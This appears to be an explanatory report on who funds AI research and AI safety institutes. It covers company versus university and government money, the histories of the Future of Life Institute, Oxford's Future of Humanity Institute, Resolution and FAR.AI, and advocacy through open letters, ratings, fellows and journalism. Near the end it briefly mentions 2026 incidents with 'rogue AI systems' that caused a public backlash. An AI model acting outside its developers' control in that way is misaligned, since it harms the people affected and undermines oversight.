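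Careful selection of training data can partly make up for a model's smaller size. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit organisation, removed duplicates and poor material from the training data for its Olmo 3.1 Think 32B model. Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters, yet Stanford HAI calls the two models' results comparable on several tests. That seems generous, since its own chart shows Olmo 3 scoring 78.1% and Grok 4 scoring 92.7% on a hard high-school mathematics contest. Still, the gap is much smaller than the difference in size would suggest.

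### Trained people

Companies hired established professors as well as new graduates. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that the number of AI faculty leaving American universities for industry rose eightfold between 2006 and the late 2010s. The total number of computer science faculty grew far more slowly.

The share of new AI PhDs who join companies is high even by the standards of commercial fields. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) compares it with a finding from synthetic biology in France, where about 40% of doctoral students from a highly industrialised laboratory went into industry.

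The share of new AI PhDs going to companies rose to 77% in 2022, then fell to 65% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, which uses a survey of American and Canadian university departments. Companies hired 280 new AI PhDs in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while the number going into academia rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the story of a brain drain from universities. The figures are evidence against a worsening drain, but companies still hired almost two in three new PhDs in 2024, and a head count can't show whether those were the strongest candidates.

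The 2024 percentage is also based on only 442 people, so a few dozen academic appointments can change it noticeably. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) used a much wider definition, covering relevant doctorates in mathematics and computer science, and counted 4,854 graduates in 2022. It reported that 70% of such graduates took private-sector jobs in 2023.

Both sides may soon have fewer graduates to compete for. The number of newly admitted doctoral students in computer science fell by 15% in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*. It fell even though applications from abroad rose by 88% between 2022 and 2025, and those from within the United States by 44%, the association found. Most of the students admitted in 2025 will not finish until around 2030, so the fall has yet to reach the job market.

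### How each input attracts the others

A researcher is worth more to an organisation that has more compute. If a researcher found a way to train models with 5% less compute, a company that spends $1 billion a year on training would save $50 million, while a university department that spends $1 million would save $50,000. The company can therefore offer a salary that no department could justify, even if the two employers value the science equally. The researcher may also prefer the company because it is the only place to test an idea at full scale.

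Better researchers then improve the company's products, which attract more users. The users supply data and revenue, and the revenue pays for more compute. A company can benefit from this cycle even if its ideas are no better than a university's at the start.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit supported by donors, and described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it set up a company that could take money from investors and pay them a limited profit, saying it wanted to increase its spending on compute and talent quickly. Donations had been enough to start a leading laboratory, but OpenAI's managers did not think donations would keep it among the leaders.

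### Models from companies, papers from universities

Universities still write most AI papers, producing 68.1% of publications worldwide in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. In the United States, companies' share was about a quarter, roughly double their share worldwide. But on the performance tests that Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson followed, companies, alone or with a university, held the record 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020.

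Companies still contribute to the most-cited AI papers, but they write fewer of them by themselves. Among the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, the number from industry fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. That count must leave out papers that company researchers wrote with people elsewhere, because Google contributed to seven of the 2024 papers and Microsoft to five. The decline may also reflect a greater reluctance to publish.

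Houssard found a similar pattern in a sample of about 9,000 papers with published code. Purely academic teams wrote most of them, and company researchers appeared mainly in mixed teams with academics. The mixed teams' papers were better received than those of other teams, and their code was used more. This doesn't prove that a company partner makes research better, since companies can choose to work with academics who are already successful. The sample also leaves out any work that companies kept secret.

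In many sciences, universities do most of the basic research and companies develop the results. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson argued that AI has not settled into this pattern, because the same model can be both a scientific advance and a product. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, a neural network design that most language models now use. It was basic research, and companies began using it almost immediately. The economist Richard Nelson's revised view of basic research allows for work that is both basic and quickly useful.

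The transformer also illustrates the older worry about spillovers, since Google published the design and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Companies have since become more guarded. In 2025 developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models and made it fully open for only four. Rivalry is a likely reason, and fear of misuse may be another.

### Comparing company and government money

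Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported that companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, while US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is global and includes much spending that was not on research, while the second covers only part of one government's budget. They also cite an estimate for the European Union that compares the two sectors on more equal terms, with companies providing 67% of AI investment and governments 33%.

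US federal agencies requested $3.316 billion for non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025, the year to September 2025, according to the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD), which coordinates federal research on computing. That request is the source of the figure of about $3.3 billion often given for actual spending, which is roughly right. NITRD described the series as non-defence, although its list of agencies included several Defense Department offices.

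After Congress had set the budget, NITRD (2026) estimated that agencies had $2.36 billion for research mainly about AI and $1.83 billion for AI work inside other computing programmes. The total, $4.19 billion, is about 2% of the $192.2 billion that the Congressional Research Service estimates for all federal research and development that year. Excluding the Defense Department, which includes DARPA, the AI total is $3.34 billion.

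Even this sum includes work unlike the research that AI companies do. The National Institutes of Health accounted for $1.26 billion of it, and more than three-quarters of that was for AI within programmes on other subjects, such as managing and analysing large data sets. The National Science Foundation had about $890 million.

In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion, about 37 times the government's non-defence figure, but that sum is capital raised, not a year's research spending. If OpenAI spent the money evenly over four years and put 40% into research (both figures are invented), it would spend $12.2 billion of it on research each year, less than four times the government's non-defence figure.

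Totals of money raised from investors can also leave out research that companies fund themselves. Google, for example, can pay its researchers out of advertising profits. The same problem affects the latest AI Index's figure for private AI investment in the United States, which Quartz reports as $285.9 billion. China's figure was only $12.4 billion, but it leaves out state-backed investment funds, which have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI companies since 2000.

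In 2019 Google's parent company, Alphabet, put $1.5 billion into DeepMind, its London research laboratory. All the non-defence US agencies together allocated the same amount to AI in 2021. DeepMind may not have spent the whole sum in one year, or all of it on research. But it was only one laboratory, so companies as a group were very probably spending several times as much on AI research as the US government. The ratio can't be calculated more exactly because most companies do not publish what they spend on AI research alone. In drug research, by contrast, companies have paid for roughly half in recent decades, and governments and non-profit organisations for the rest.

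### The public research behind company AI

One reply to these figures is that companies built on decades of research they did not pay for. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) points out that researchers at three universities and the Stanford Research Institute did much of the first work on the ARPANET, the computer network that grew into the internet. PageRank, the method of ranking web pages that made Google successful, came from graduate research at Stanford, which patented it. Public money also paid for much of the training of the people companies hired.

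Even a famous success of company research relied on work by outside scientists. DeepMind trained its program for predicting the shapes of proteins on a public archive of protein structures that scientists had filled over about half a century. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the program. Chesterman and Loy present the award as a sign that discovery was moving out of universities, although the third winner, David Baker, worked at the University of Washington.

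This reply is correct about the history and makes a good case that companies owe something to public funding. It does not explain why companies made more use of the published research than universities did, since it was open to both. Companies could do so because only they could afford the compute, data and salaries.

A stronger version of the reply held that private funders would be too impatient to continue the work. In 2018 Axios' *A power shift in AI funding may hobble the U.S.* quoted Will Carter of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He said that private funders typically wanted results within about three years, which he considered too short for meaningful advances in AI, and he expected them to concentrate on quick applications of existing methods. He was wrong about the advances. OpenAI worked for seven years before it released ChatGPT, and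 company laboratories have since produced most of the leading models. His concern may still apply to subjects that companies have less reason to study.

### A return to the years before the war?

Borsato and Llerena argue that companies' leading role in research has a precedent. Before the Second World War, American industry paid for and carried out most of the country's research. Large companies such as General Electric, Kodak and DuPont ran their own laboratories and relied on universities mainly to train people. When General Electric and Westinghouse built a national electricity network, for example, universities set up courses to train the engineers.

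The Second World War brought universities so much federal money that they no longer had to court companies for funds. This money also made academic research less useful to some companies. DuPont found that it could not rely on publicly funded work as it had before, because competitors could read the same results. Borsato and Llerena see the period from 1945 to the 1980s as a temporary departure from the norm. They see the older pattern in today's AI research, in which large firms dominate, recruit many PhDs and own most of the patents, while public money comes from many separate agencies.

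Their figures for American research and development as a whole support part of this. The federal government paid for about 64% of it on average between 1953 and 1964, and industry for 34%. Industry paid for slightly more than the government between 1979 and 1988, and for about two-thirds of the total between 2007 and 2020. Companies had therefore become the main funders of American research well before deep learning, and AI research followed this general trend late.

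The resemblance is weaker in the companies' work. Most pre-war company laboratories turned existing knowledge into products, and much of the science their engineers used was elementary. Some also looked for outside inventions that their companies could buy. No company then seems to have led a young science as Google and OpenAI have led AI. Borsato and Llerena note other differences, including the larger number of governments and international bodies now involved and the attention to aims beyond industrial growth.

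Borsato and Llerena use the comparison to answer the fear that close ties with industry will damage universities, and say that the evidence of long-term harm to science is weak. Universities survived the earlier arrangement, and some new subjects, such as chemical engineering, grew out of it. But Borsato and Llerena also say that the United States largely borrowed its technology from abroad in those years, especially from Europe. American companies could get by with little basic research of their own partly because other countries were doing it.

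## How institutes for the study of AI's future are founded, funded and closed

Companies took over building AI, but the study of what very capable AI might do to humanity began mostly outside them, in small institutes funded by donations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute as a charity in 2000, and it later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005, and similar institutes followed in Britain and the United States.

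The table sorts the best-known institutes by form. The technical nonprofits are also legally charities, but they need bigger budgets because they spend more on engineers and compute.

| Form | Examples | Who employs the staff | Who can block a hire or a gift | Usual income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent charity | MIRI (2000), Future of Life Institute (2014), Center for AI Safety (2022) | The charity | Its directors | Gifts from a few wealthy donors |
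| University centre | FHI (2005–2024), Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2012) and Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (2016), Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) | The university | The host department and the university's administrators | Gifts, foundation grants and academic research grants |
| Technical nonprofit | Redwood Research (2021), FAR.AI (2022), METR (2023) | The nonprofit | Its directors | Large grants from a few grantmakers |

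The directors of a charity can hire anyone they can afford, but the head of a university centre needs consent to hire from a department that may work on largely unrelated subjects. In return, the centre gets the use of the university's name, access to its students, and a better chance at public research grants. Donors seldom have a formal veto in either case, but they can decline to give again.

The same few people helped start and fund several of these institutes. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, co-founded both the Cambridge existential risk centre and the Future of Life Institute and gave money to FHI at Oxford, according to Fortune (2020). He had become worried about AI as an early investor in DeepMind. The Cambridge centre's first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been FHI's administrator, according to FHI's final report, Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute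 2005-2024* (2024).

### Elon Musk's $10 million

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico, after which Elon Musk promised it $10 million for research. The institute was less than a year old and had no paid staff. Its income in 2014 was $201,329, according to the tax returns in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. Musk also advised the Cambridge centre, CSER, which announced that most of the $10 million would go to technical research (CSER, 2015).

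The institute published a request for proposals, a funder's call for projects on subjects it has chosen. Nearly 300 teams applied. A review panel picked 37 to share about $7 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Musk's money covered $6 million of this, and the other $1,186,000 came from Open Philanthropy. That grantmaker, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is now the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research.

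According to Open Philanthropy's account of the competition, Musk required the institute to spend his $6 million evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Applicants could ask for one, two or three years of funding. The institute could take on no more projects once the first year's $2 million was allocated, so every one-year project left money in later years that no project could use. Open Philanthropy's grant got around this limit, and its staff also persuaded many applicants to spread their budgets over a longer period.

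Other terms were awkward for universities. The institute capped overheads, such as buildings and administration, at 15% of a project's direct costs, and some applicants did not know whether they should negotiate this with their employers. It also told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some strong teams withdrew between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were part of the reason, and that this might help explain why the winning projects included rather little on deep learning, which came to dominate AI.

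The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. In *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the University of Oxford predicted that the award would make FHI the world's largest institute working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human AI. Most of the other awards were much smaller. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main American association of AI researchers, proposed systems that would detect situations their designers had not foreseen. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI worked on keeping the interests of superintelligent systems in line with human values. Other grants funded studies of autonomous weapons, legal liability and the economic effects of AI, and one of $88,050 went to a summer programme for gifted high-school students.

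Grace (2015) reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* that her project, which studied how AI was likely to develop, had received $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute and $8,700 from FHI. The money would pay one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

Several winners became prominent. Paul Christiano, who proposed to study systems guided by what a human operator would have done, later helped develop methods for training AI models from human feedback. Owain Evans, who wanted to infer people's preferences even when they plan badly or act on impulse, later helped create a test of truthfulness that major developers still use, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. The grants may not deserve much credit. A panel that picks 37 teams from nearly 300 should find some people who would have done well anyway,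 and Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the projects could have found money elsewhere.

A better argument for the programme's importance is that it was the first formal call for proposals in the field and the first set of grants aimed at getting mainstream academics to work on AI safety. The winners included Dietterich and Francesca Rossi, who was president of the main international AI conference organisation. Their participation made the subject easier for other academics to take up, though nobody can say by how much.

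The programme did not give the Future of Life Institute a lasting income. It spent $9.4 million from 2015 to 2018, and by 2020 its donations had fallen to $481,825.

### The Buterin gift

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ether, made a very large donation to the institute, which recorded $670.5 million in contributions that year, about 1,400 times as much as the year before. Three years later it still had only around two dozen employees, Bordelon (2024) reported in *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*.

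The gift was worth less than the headline figure. According to ProPublica's figures, the institute lost $123.6 million selling assets in 2021 and another $90 million in 2022, probably because cryptocurrency fell in price before the institute could sell it. Together, these losses equaled almost a third of the contributions it had recorded.

The Future of Life Institute probably moved much of Buterin's money to one or more related organisations in 2022, rather than giving it away. That year it reported expenses of $379 million, of which salaries made up about $2 million, and its net assets fell from $537.1 million to $11.6 million. But according to the institute's *Finances*, it spent $46.2 million in 2025 and covered the gap between income and spending from funds that work as an endowment. The charity that files the tax returns had only $5.1 million at the end of 2024, so another body must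 hold the endowment. The returns also show that a related organisation paid the president's salary in 2023 and 2024.

If most of the $379 million went there, spending $46 million a year would use about 12% of it annually, more than twice the rate at which US law requires most private foundations to spend. The endowment would last roughly eight years without new gifts or investment returns.

The money made the institute a funder as well as a campaigner. In 2025 it gave $26.7 million to other charities, and spent $5.8 million on media and outreach and $5 million on staff. The institute says that Buterin has no part in its decisions and that it takes no money from governments or from companies trying to build AI as capable as people. Tallinn, who has also donated, sits on its five-member board.

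An endowment frees an institute from having to please donors. The Future of Life Institute reported raising only $85,000 from individual and new donors in 2024, but its endowment meant it did not depend on those donations. However, donors who think the institute is making a mistake cannot correct it by withholding their money, so a board of five people has nearly all the responsibility.

### The rise of the Future of Humanity Institute

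FHI also began with a gift from one rich man, the computer entrepreneur James Martin. He gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest donation in its history, and a small part of it funded FHI for its first three years. According to Sandberg, Martin's school at Oxford provided about 60% of FHI's income up to 2016, the insurance company Amlin 20%, and private donors the remaining 20%.

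FHI was short of money in its early years. It had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they took on some work mainly for the funding. A European Union project on human enhancement was close to their interests. Amlin's project, on whether insurers were creating a shared risk by relying on the same catastrophe models, was less so. One member complained online at the time that academic funding forced the institute into less relevant work, which private donors might then hold against it.

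Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) became a bestseller, and FHI's funding rose sharply. The European Research Council, a public funder, awarded it €2 million. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, at the time the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty, which housed the institute. FHI could now choose its own questions. At its peak it had around 40 staff, and according to Ough it had outgrown the faculty.

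FHI could not spend the money freely. The university employed the institute's staff and applied its own pay scales. Faculty members from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, and Sandberg writes that it was nearly impossible to hire senior people from outside philosophy. FHI's staff invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails, the number needed to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

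### Why Oxford closed it

In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising funds, with occasional exceptions. Much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. FHI's largest team, which studied how governments and companies should manage AI, left in 2021 and became an independent charity, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Many junior researchers left too. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

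In its own account, FHI blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Former staff told Ough about projects they had lost. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project there and wanted to extend it worldwide. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the expansion never happened because the university found the money too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit meant to hire outside software engineers.

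The university has said very little about the closure. It stated that "we regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research" and that, after doing so, it had decided to close the institute. It also acknowledged FHI's contribution to the field. According to Bostrom, university officials told him privately that they lacked the administrative capacity to manage FHI.

Most of the detailed evidence therefore comes from FHI's side, and Ough's article appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine Open Philanthropy also funds. Some of this evidence still supports the university. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had run much of FHI's administration, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff travelled without risk assessments, used the wrong email system and once left the faculty paying the monthly bill for a guest's SIM card. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the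 programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter arguing that Bostrom put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that FHI did not invest enough in those relations.

In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he had made a racist claim about intelligence and used a racial slur. The university suspended him while it investigated, then concluded in August that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere. It told him that the email had played no part in the closure. The freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the email cannot have caused it, but it may have left FHI with fewer defenders.

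FHI and the faculty agree on more than their quarrel suggests. FHI wanted to hire quickly, across disciplines, for work it judged important, while the faculty valued papers in leading philosophy journals and made appointments slowly. The difference hardly mattered while FHI was small, but a gift large enough to pay for dozens of people created work for the faculty's administrators, who had little to gain from it.

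FHI's donor, Open Philanthropy, could not fix the problem either. FHI asked it to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff told Ough that this was badly received. Threatening to withdraw the gift would have put little pressure on Oxford, which was already preventing FHI from spending it.

FHI's senior staff considered making the institute independent, moving it to one of Oxford's colleges or moving it to the physics faculty. They were reluctant to give up the Oxford name, and none of the plans worked. Bostrom later said he wished he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020. The governance team's success outside the university suggests that leaving was realistic, at least for a group with a clear subject and willing donors.

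Universities can house such groups. The Global Priorities Institute, which also studied very broad questions in the same faculty, outlasted FHI. Ough describes it as less zany than FHI and easier for academics to understand. Oxford also gave FHI its start, when few other funders would have paid for research on human extinction.

### Resolution and the $160 million grant

Resolution, a nonprofit launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving that July, about 23 times the total value of the 37 awards made in 2015. Coefficient's chief executive called it Coefficient's biggest grant for technical AI safety, and Pirate Wires (2026) estimated that it was around four times what Musk gave OpenAI in its early days as a nonprofit.

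Resolution works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Its head, Geoffrey Irving, was chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. Other founders came from that institute and from Timaeus, a small nonprofit that uses mathematics to study how neural networks learn. The founders want theoretical reasons to expect that a system that behaves well in training will also behave well where people cannot check it. Resolution plans to pursue several methods at once, without claiming that any one of them will probably work, and to have AI models do much of the research.

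Its founders offer three reasons for doing this in one large organisation. Researchers in the same building can combine partial results quickly. If superintelligent AI arrives within a few years, separate groups that exchange ideas every six months would get only a few chances to do so. Automated research needs good engineers and a lot of compute, which small nonprofits struggle to afford. A large organisation can also share the cost of the security that AI companies may demand before they let outsiders use their most capable models.

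Of the $160 million grant, $108 million is unconditional. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs. The founders hope to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, so the unconditional part comes to between $1.35 million and $2.7 million per person. Nobody has announced how long it must last. If Resolution had 60 staff who each cost $600,000 a year, including overheads, the unconditional money would last three years with no spending on compute, or two years with $18 million a year spent on compute (these costs are invented). Resolution will use the compute to run AI models and do small and medium-sized experiments. Even the full $160 million would not pay for training a leading model.

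Resolution also promises pay well above what nonprofits and universities offer, though its staff will receive nothing to match the shares that AI companies give their employees. A small part of the budget is for regranting, in which Resolution itself chooses other researchers to fund.

Resolution's structure looks almost as if it were designed to avoid FHI's troubles. A few research directors have wide freedom over whom they hire and what their teams study, and they report to Irving, with no faculty above them. The money also came quickly, six weeks after the first conversation with Coefficient. Resolution doesn't depend on a host as FHI did, but it does depend on Coefficient, its only funder for now. It also needs AI companies' models to do its research. The founders stayed outside those companies partly because they "might need to yell" if they find that alignment is too hard. A company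 that disliked that message could make it harder for Resolution to use its newest models, a risk that grants can't remove.

### FAR.AI's five funders

FAR.AI, a technical nonprofit founded in 2022, raised more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the main supporters were Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, and the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

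FAR.AI plans to use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, and to fund a new team on technical questions of AI policy, places for more than 20 research fellows a year, and a third annual workshop. The new commitments amount to at most $1 million for each researcher, and less after paying for the fellows and events. Resolution, by contrast, plans to spend nearly all its money on research by experienced people.

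FAR.AI argues that having several funders makes it more resilient and protects its independence. This is plausible, but the list of funders alone doesn't prove it, because FAR.AI did not publish how much each one gave. Coefficient could have provided most of the total. Some of the others make fairly small grants. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the AI Safety Fund gave 11 recipients just over $5 million in one round, an average of less than half a million dollars each. Grants of that size could sustain a few projects if Coefficient withdrew, but they could not pay for 30 researchers. One of the five funders also gets money from the AI companies whose systems FAR.AI tests, a source that the Future of Life Institute refuses.

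### What makes institutes fragile

The field relies heavily on one donor, Coefficient. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025, while the next largest funder on its list gave $60 million. Coefficient has also promised Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years. An institute that lost Coefficient's support would struggle to replace it.

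The institutes have hoped for a second large donor before and been disappointed. In the summer of 2022, FHI staff were among many people travelling between Oxford and the Bahamas, where the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning large donations for work on humanity's long-run future. His businesses collapsed that autumn amid fraud. The institutes lost the money they had expected, and the collapse damaged the reputation of people who had been close to him.

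Short grants weaken institutes in a different way. Unlike DARPA's long contracts of the 1960s, the 2015 grant to AI Impacts paid for only one year of part-time work. Sandberg concluded from FHI's experience that long-term funding with few restrictions on subject is worth more than a large sum. He also defends short employment contracts, because Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone. FHI took chances on unusual candidates by hiring them for two or three years, then offered perhaps 30% of them an extension. This works only if the institute can expect to outlast its contracts and is allowed to hire replacements.

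Institutes also compete for staff with frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models. Jan Leike, for example, worked at FHI before he led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it now encourages the groups it funds to budget for higher salaries so that they can compete for the best people.

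Higher pay may keep some researchers out of the companies, but it can't quickly produce more people with ten years' experience. Until there are more of them, part of the new money will only move researchers between institutes. Resolution's first staff came from a government institute and another nonprofit, and its founders admit they may worsen the shortage of people able to lead new groups. They do not plan to hire beginners who need a lot of supervision. FHI trained such beginners in a two-year programme until the hiring freeze stopped it from taking more.

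## How institutes address the public and governments

Donors to AI safety also pay for reports, open letters, training and media work for the public or officials rather than other researchers. For about a decade, most of this work targeted elites. Wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants that urged leading institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). More recently, some groups have also tried to reach a mass audience.

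### Open letters

Open letters are inexpensive to produce. The money pays for staff who draft the text, recruit well-known signatories, check names and brief reporters. The organiser controls the wording, and everyone else can only sign or decline.

| Date | Organiser | Request | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Future of Life Institute | More research on making AI reliable and beneficial | More than 8,000 |
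| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 30,000 |
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Several hundred researchers, executives and public figures |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | A ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | More than 100,000 |

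Few AI researchers had reason to oppose the Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter, which came with a list of research topics. A $10 million donation from Elon Musk then funded work on such topics. The institute's 2023 letter asked companies to pause valuable work, and no leading company did. Musk signed it and started his own AI company the same year. The institute also had to remove false signatures from the letter, including one in the name of China's president, Xi Jinping.

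The Center for AI Safety's statement was a single sentence that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no remedy, so the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government was looking at the risk carefully, and eight days after the statement he announced an international summit on AI safety. But he had met the heads of the same three companies the week before the statement came out, so he may well have held the summit without it.

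The Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. Both letters appeared during that period, but ChatGPT also spread and OpenAI released GPT-4, so Pew's surveys cannot separate the effects of these events.

The signatories of the 2025 statement ranged from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, to Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that a year later Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI. It also describes a public backlash after several months of incidents with rogue AI systems, which gave candidates a reason to take up the subject apart from the statement.

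The Future of Life Institute has since worked harder to build a coalition. In January 2026 it gathered about 90 people in a New Orleans hotel, including church leaders, union representatives, progressive strategists and pro-Trump commentators. They learned who else was coming only when they entered the room, according to AIChief's *AI's Political Resistance Rises* (2026). The meeting produced the Pro-Human AI Declaration, published that March. Its supporters want humans to stay in charge and companies to be accountable, but as The Philadelphia Inquirer notes, they don't necessarily share the institute's worst fears.

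### Reports, ratings and think tanks

The Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index, which reduces a complicated judgement about each company to a grade that reporters can quote. The institute chooses what to measure and collects the evidence, and a panel of outside experts awards the grades. The highest grade in the summer 2025 edition was a C+, but nobody has shown that a poor grade makes a company safer.

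Even harsh ratings of AI companies can raise questions about the rater's independence. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* objects that the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies, is Jaan Tallinn, who led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. An Anthropic researcher also advises SaferAI on its methods. The article concedes that SaferAI's downgrades suggest its ratings are not simply favorable.

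Institutes also publish through partners that have more influence with officials. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners, which the Future of Life Institute supported. The survey found urgent concern about catastrophic risks from AI and about how unprepared policymakers were. It may overstate how common these views are, because people who were already worried may have been more willing to answer.

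Georgetown University opened a think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy to spend over five years. Its analysts write free reports, translate Chinese documents and brief officials. They are employed by Georgetown and reach their own conclusions. Open Philanthropy's influence came mainly from choosing to fund the subject on that scale. Much of CSET's research is about computer chips, skilled workers and China's military rather than human extinction.

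CSET has influenced government most clearly through its people. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, went to the White House in 2021 and became head of the RAND Corporation in 2022. CSET researchers had also argued for limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China before the US government imposed broad controls in October 2022. Officials had strong reasons of their own for the controls, so it is hard to say how much the research influenced them.

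Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI, after receiving more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

### Fellows in government offices

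The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that began in 2022, trains people with technical knowledge and pays them to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" Horizon and that some Horizon fellows were working on AI for Democratic senators (cited in Tani, 2025, *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*).

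Scientific societies have paid for fellows in Congress since the 1970s, because members of Congress need expert advice and have small staff budgets. The host office supervises the fellows and assigns their work, but Horizon chooses whom to train and put forward. That gives it some influence over the advice offices receive, even if it never instructs the fellows.

*DC vs. Silicon Valley* makes the stronger claim that effective altruists in Congress, agencies and think tanks were pressing for rules that included licences for AI companies and restrictions on open-source models. Effective altruists belong to a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good per dollar. It is easier to show that they held these positions than that they got the rules they wanted. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports an industry-backed group's point that supporters of regulation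 still needed 60 votes in the Senate in October 2026.

No published study has compared offices that took a Horizon fellow with similar offices that did not. Such a comparison could still mislead, because an office that asks for an AI expert probably already cares more about AI. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff list a lack of feedback loops among the problems of philanthropy in this area. A donor who pays for a fellow can learn where the fellow worked, but seldom what would have happened without the fellow.

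### Journalism

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit launched in 2022, pays reporters to cover AI. Its fellows train for three months and then spend nine months in a newsroom. Salaries range from $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows, according to the center's *Fellowship* page.

In October 2026 the news site Semafor reported that Tarbell would also spend $10 million on AI journalism by the end of 2027. The money would go as grants to newsrooms and other ambitious reporting projects (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). *Machine Gods*, a video podcast made in partnership with NPR, the American public broadcaster, received $480,000, and NPR's own team covering power and influence received $250,000. Tarbell had committed about $400,000 in grants over the previous four years (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for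 AI journalism by end of 2027*).

Tarbell gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, which provided 89% of the roughly $26 million in grants since 2022 listed in Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. Tallinn provided another 8%.

Newsrooms keep control of what they publish. Tarbell says it has one firewall between its donors and its work and another between itself and the newsrooms. It names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. But it chooses which subjects it wants to fund, and its priorities include investigations of AI companies and of lobbying, developments in China, and AI's "transformative potential" (Roush 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). These priorities can increase the number of critical stories about AI companies even if nobody at Tarbell sees a draft.

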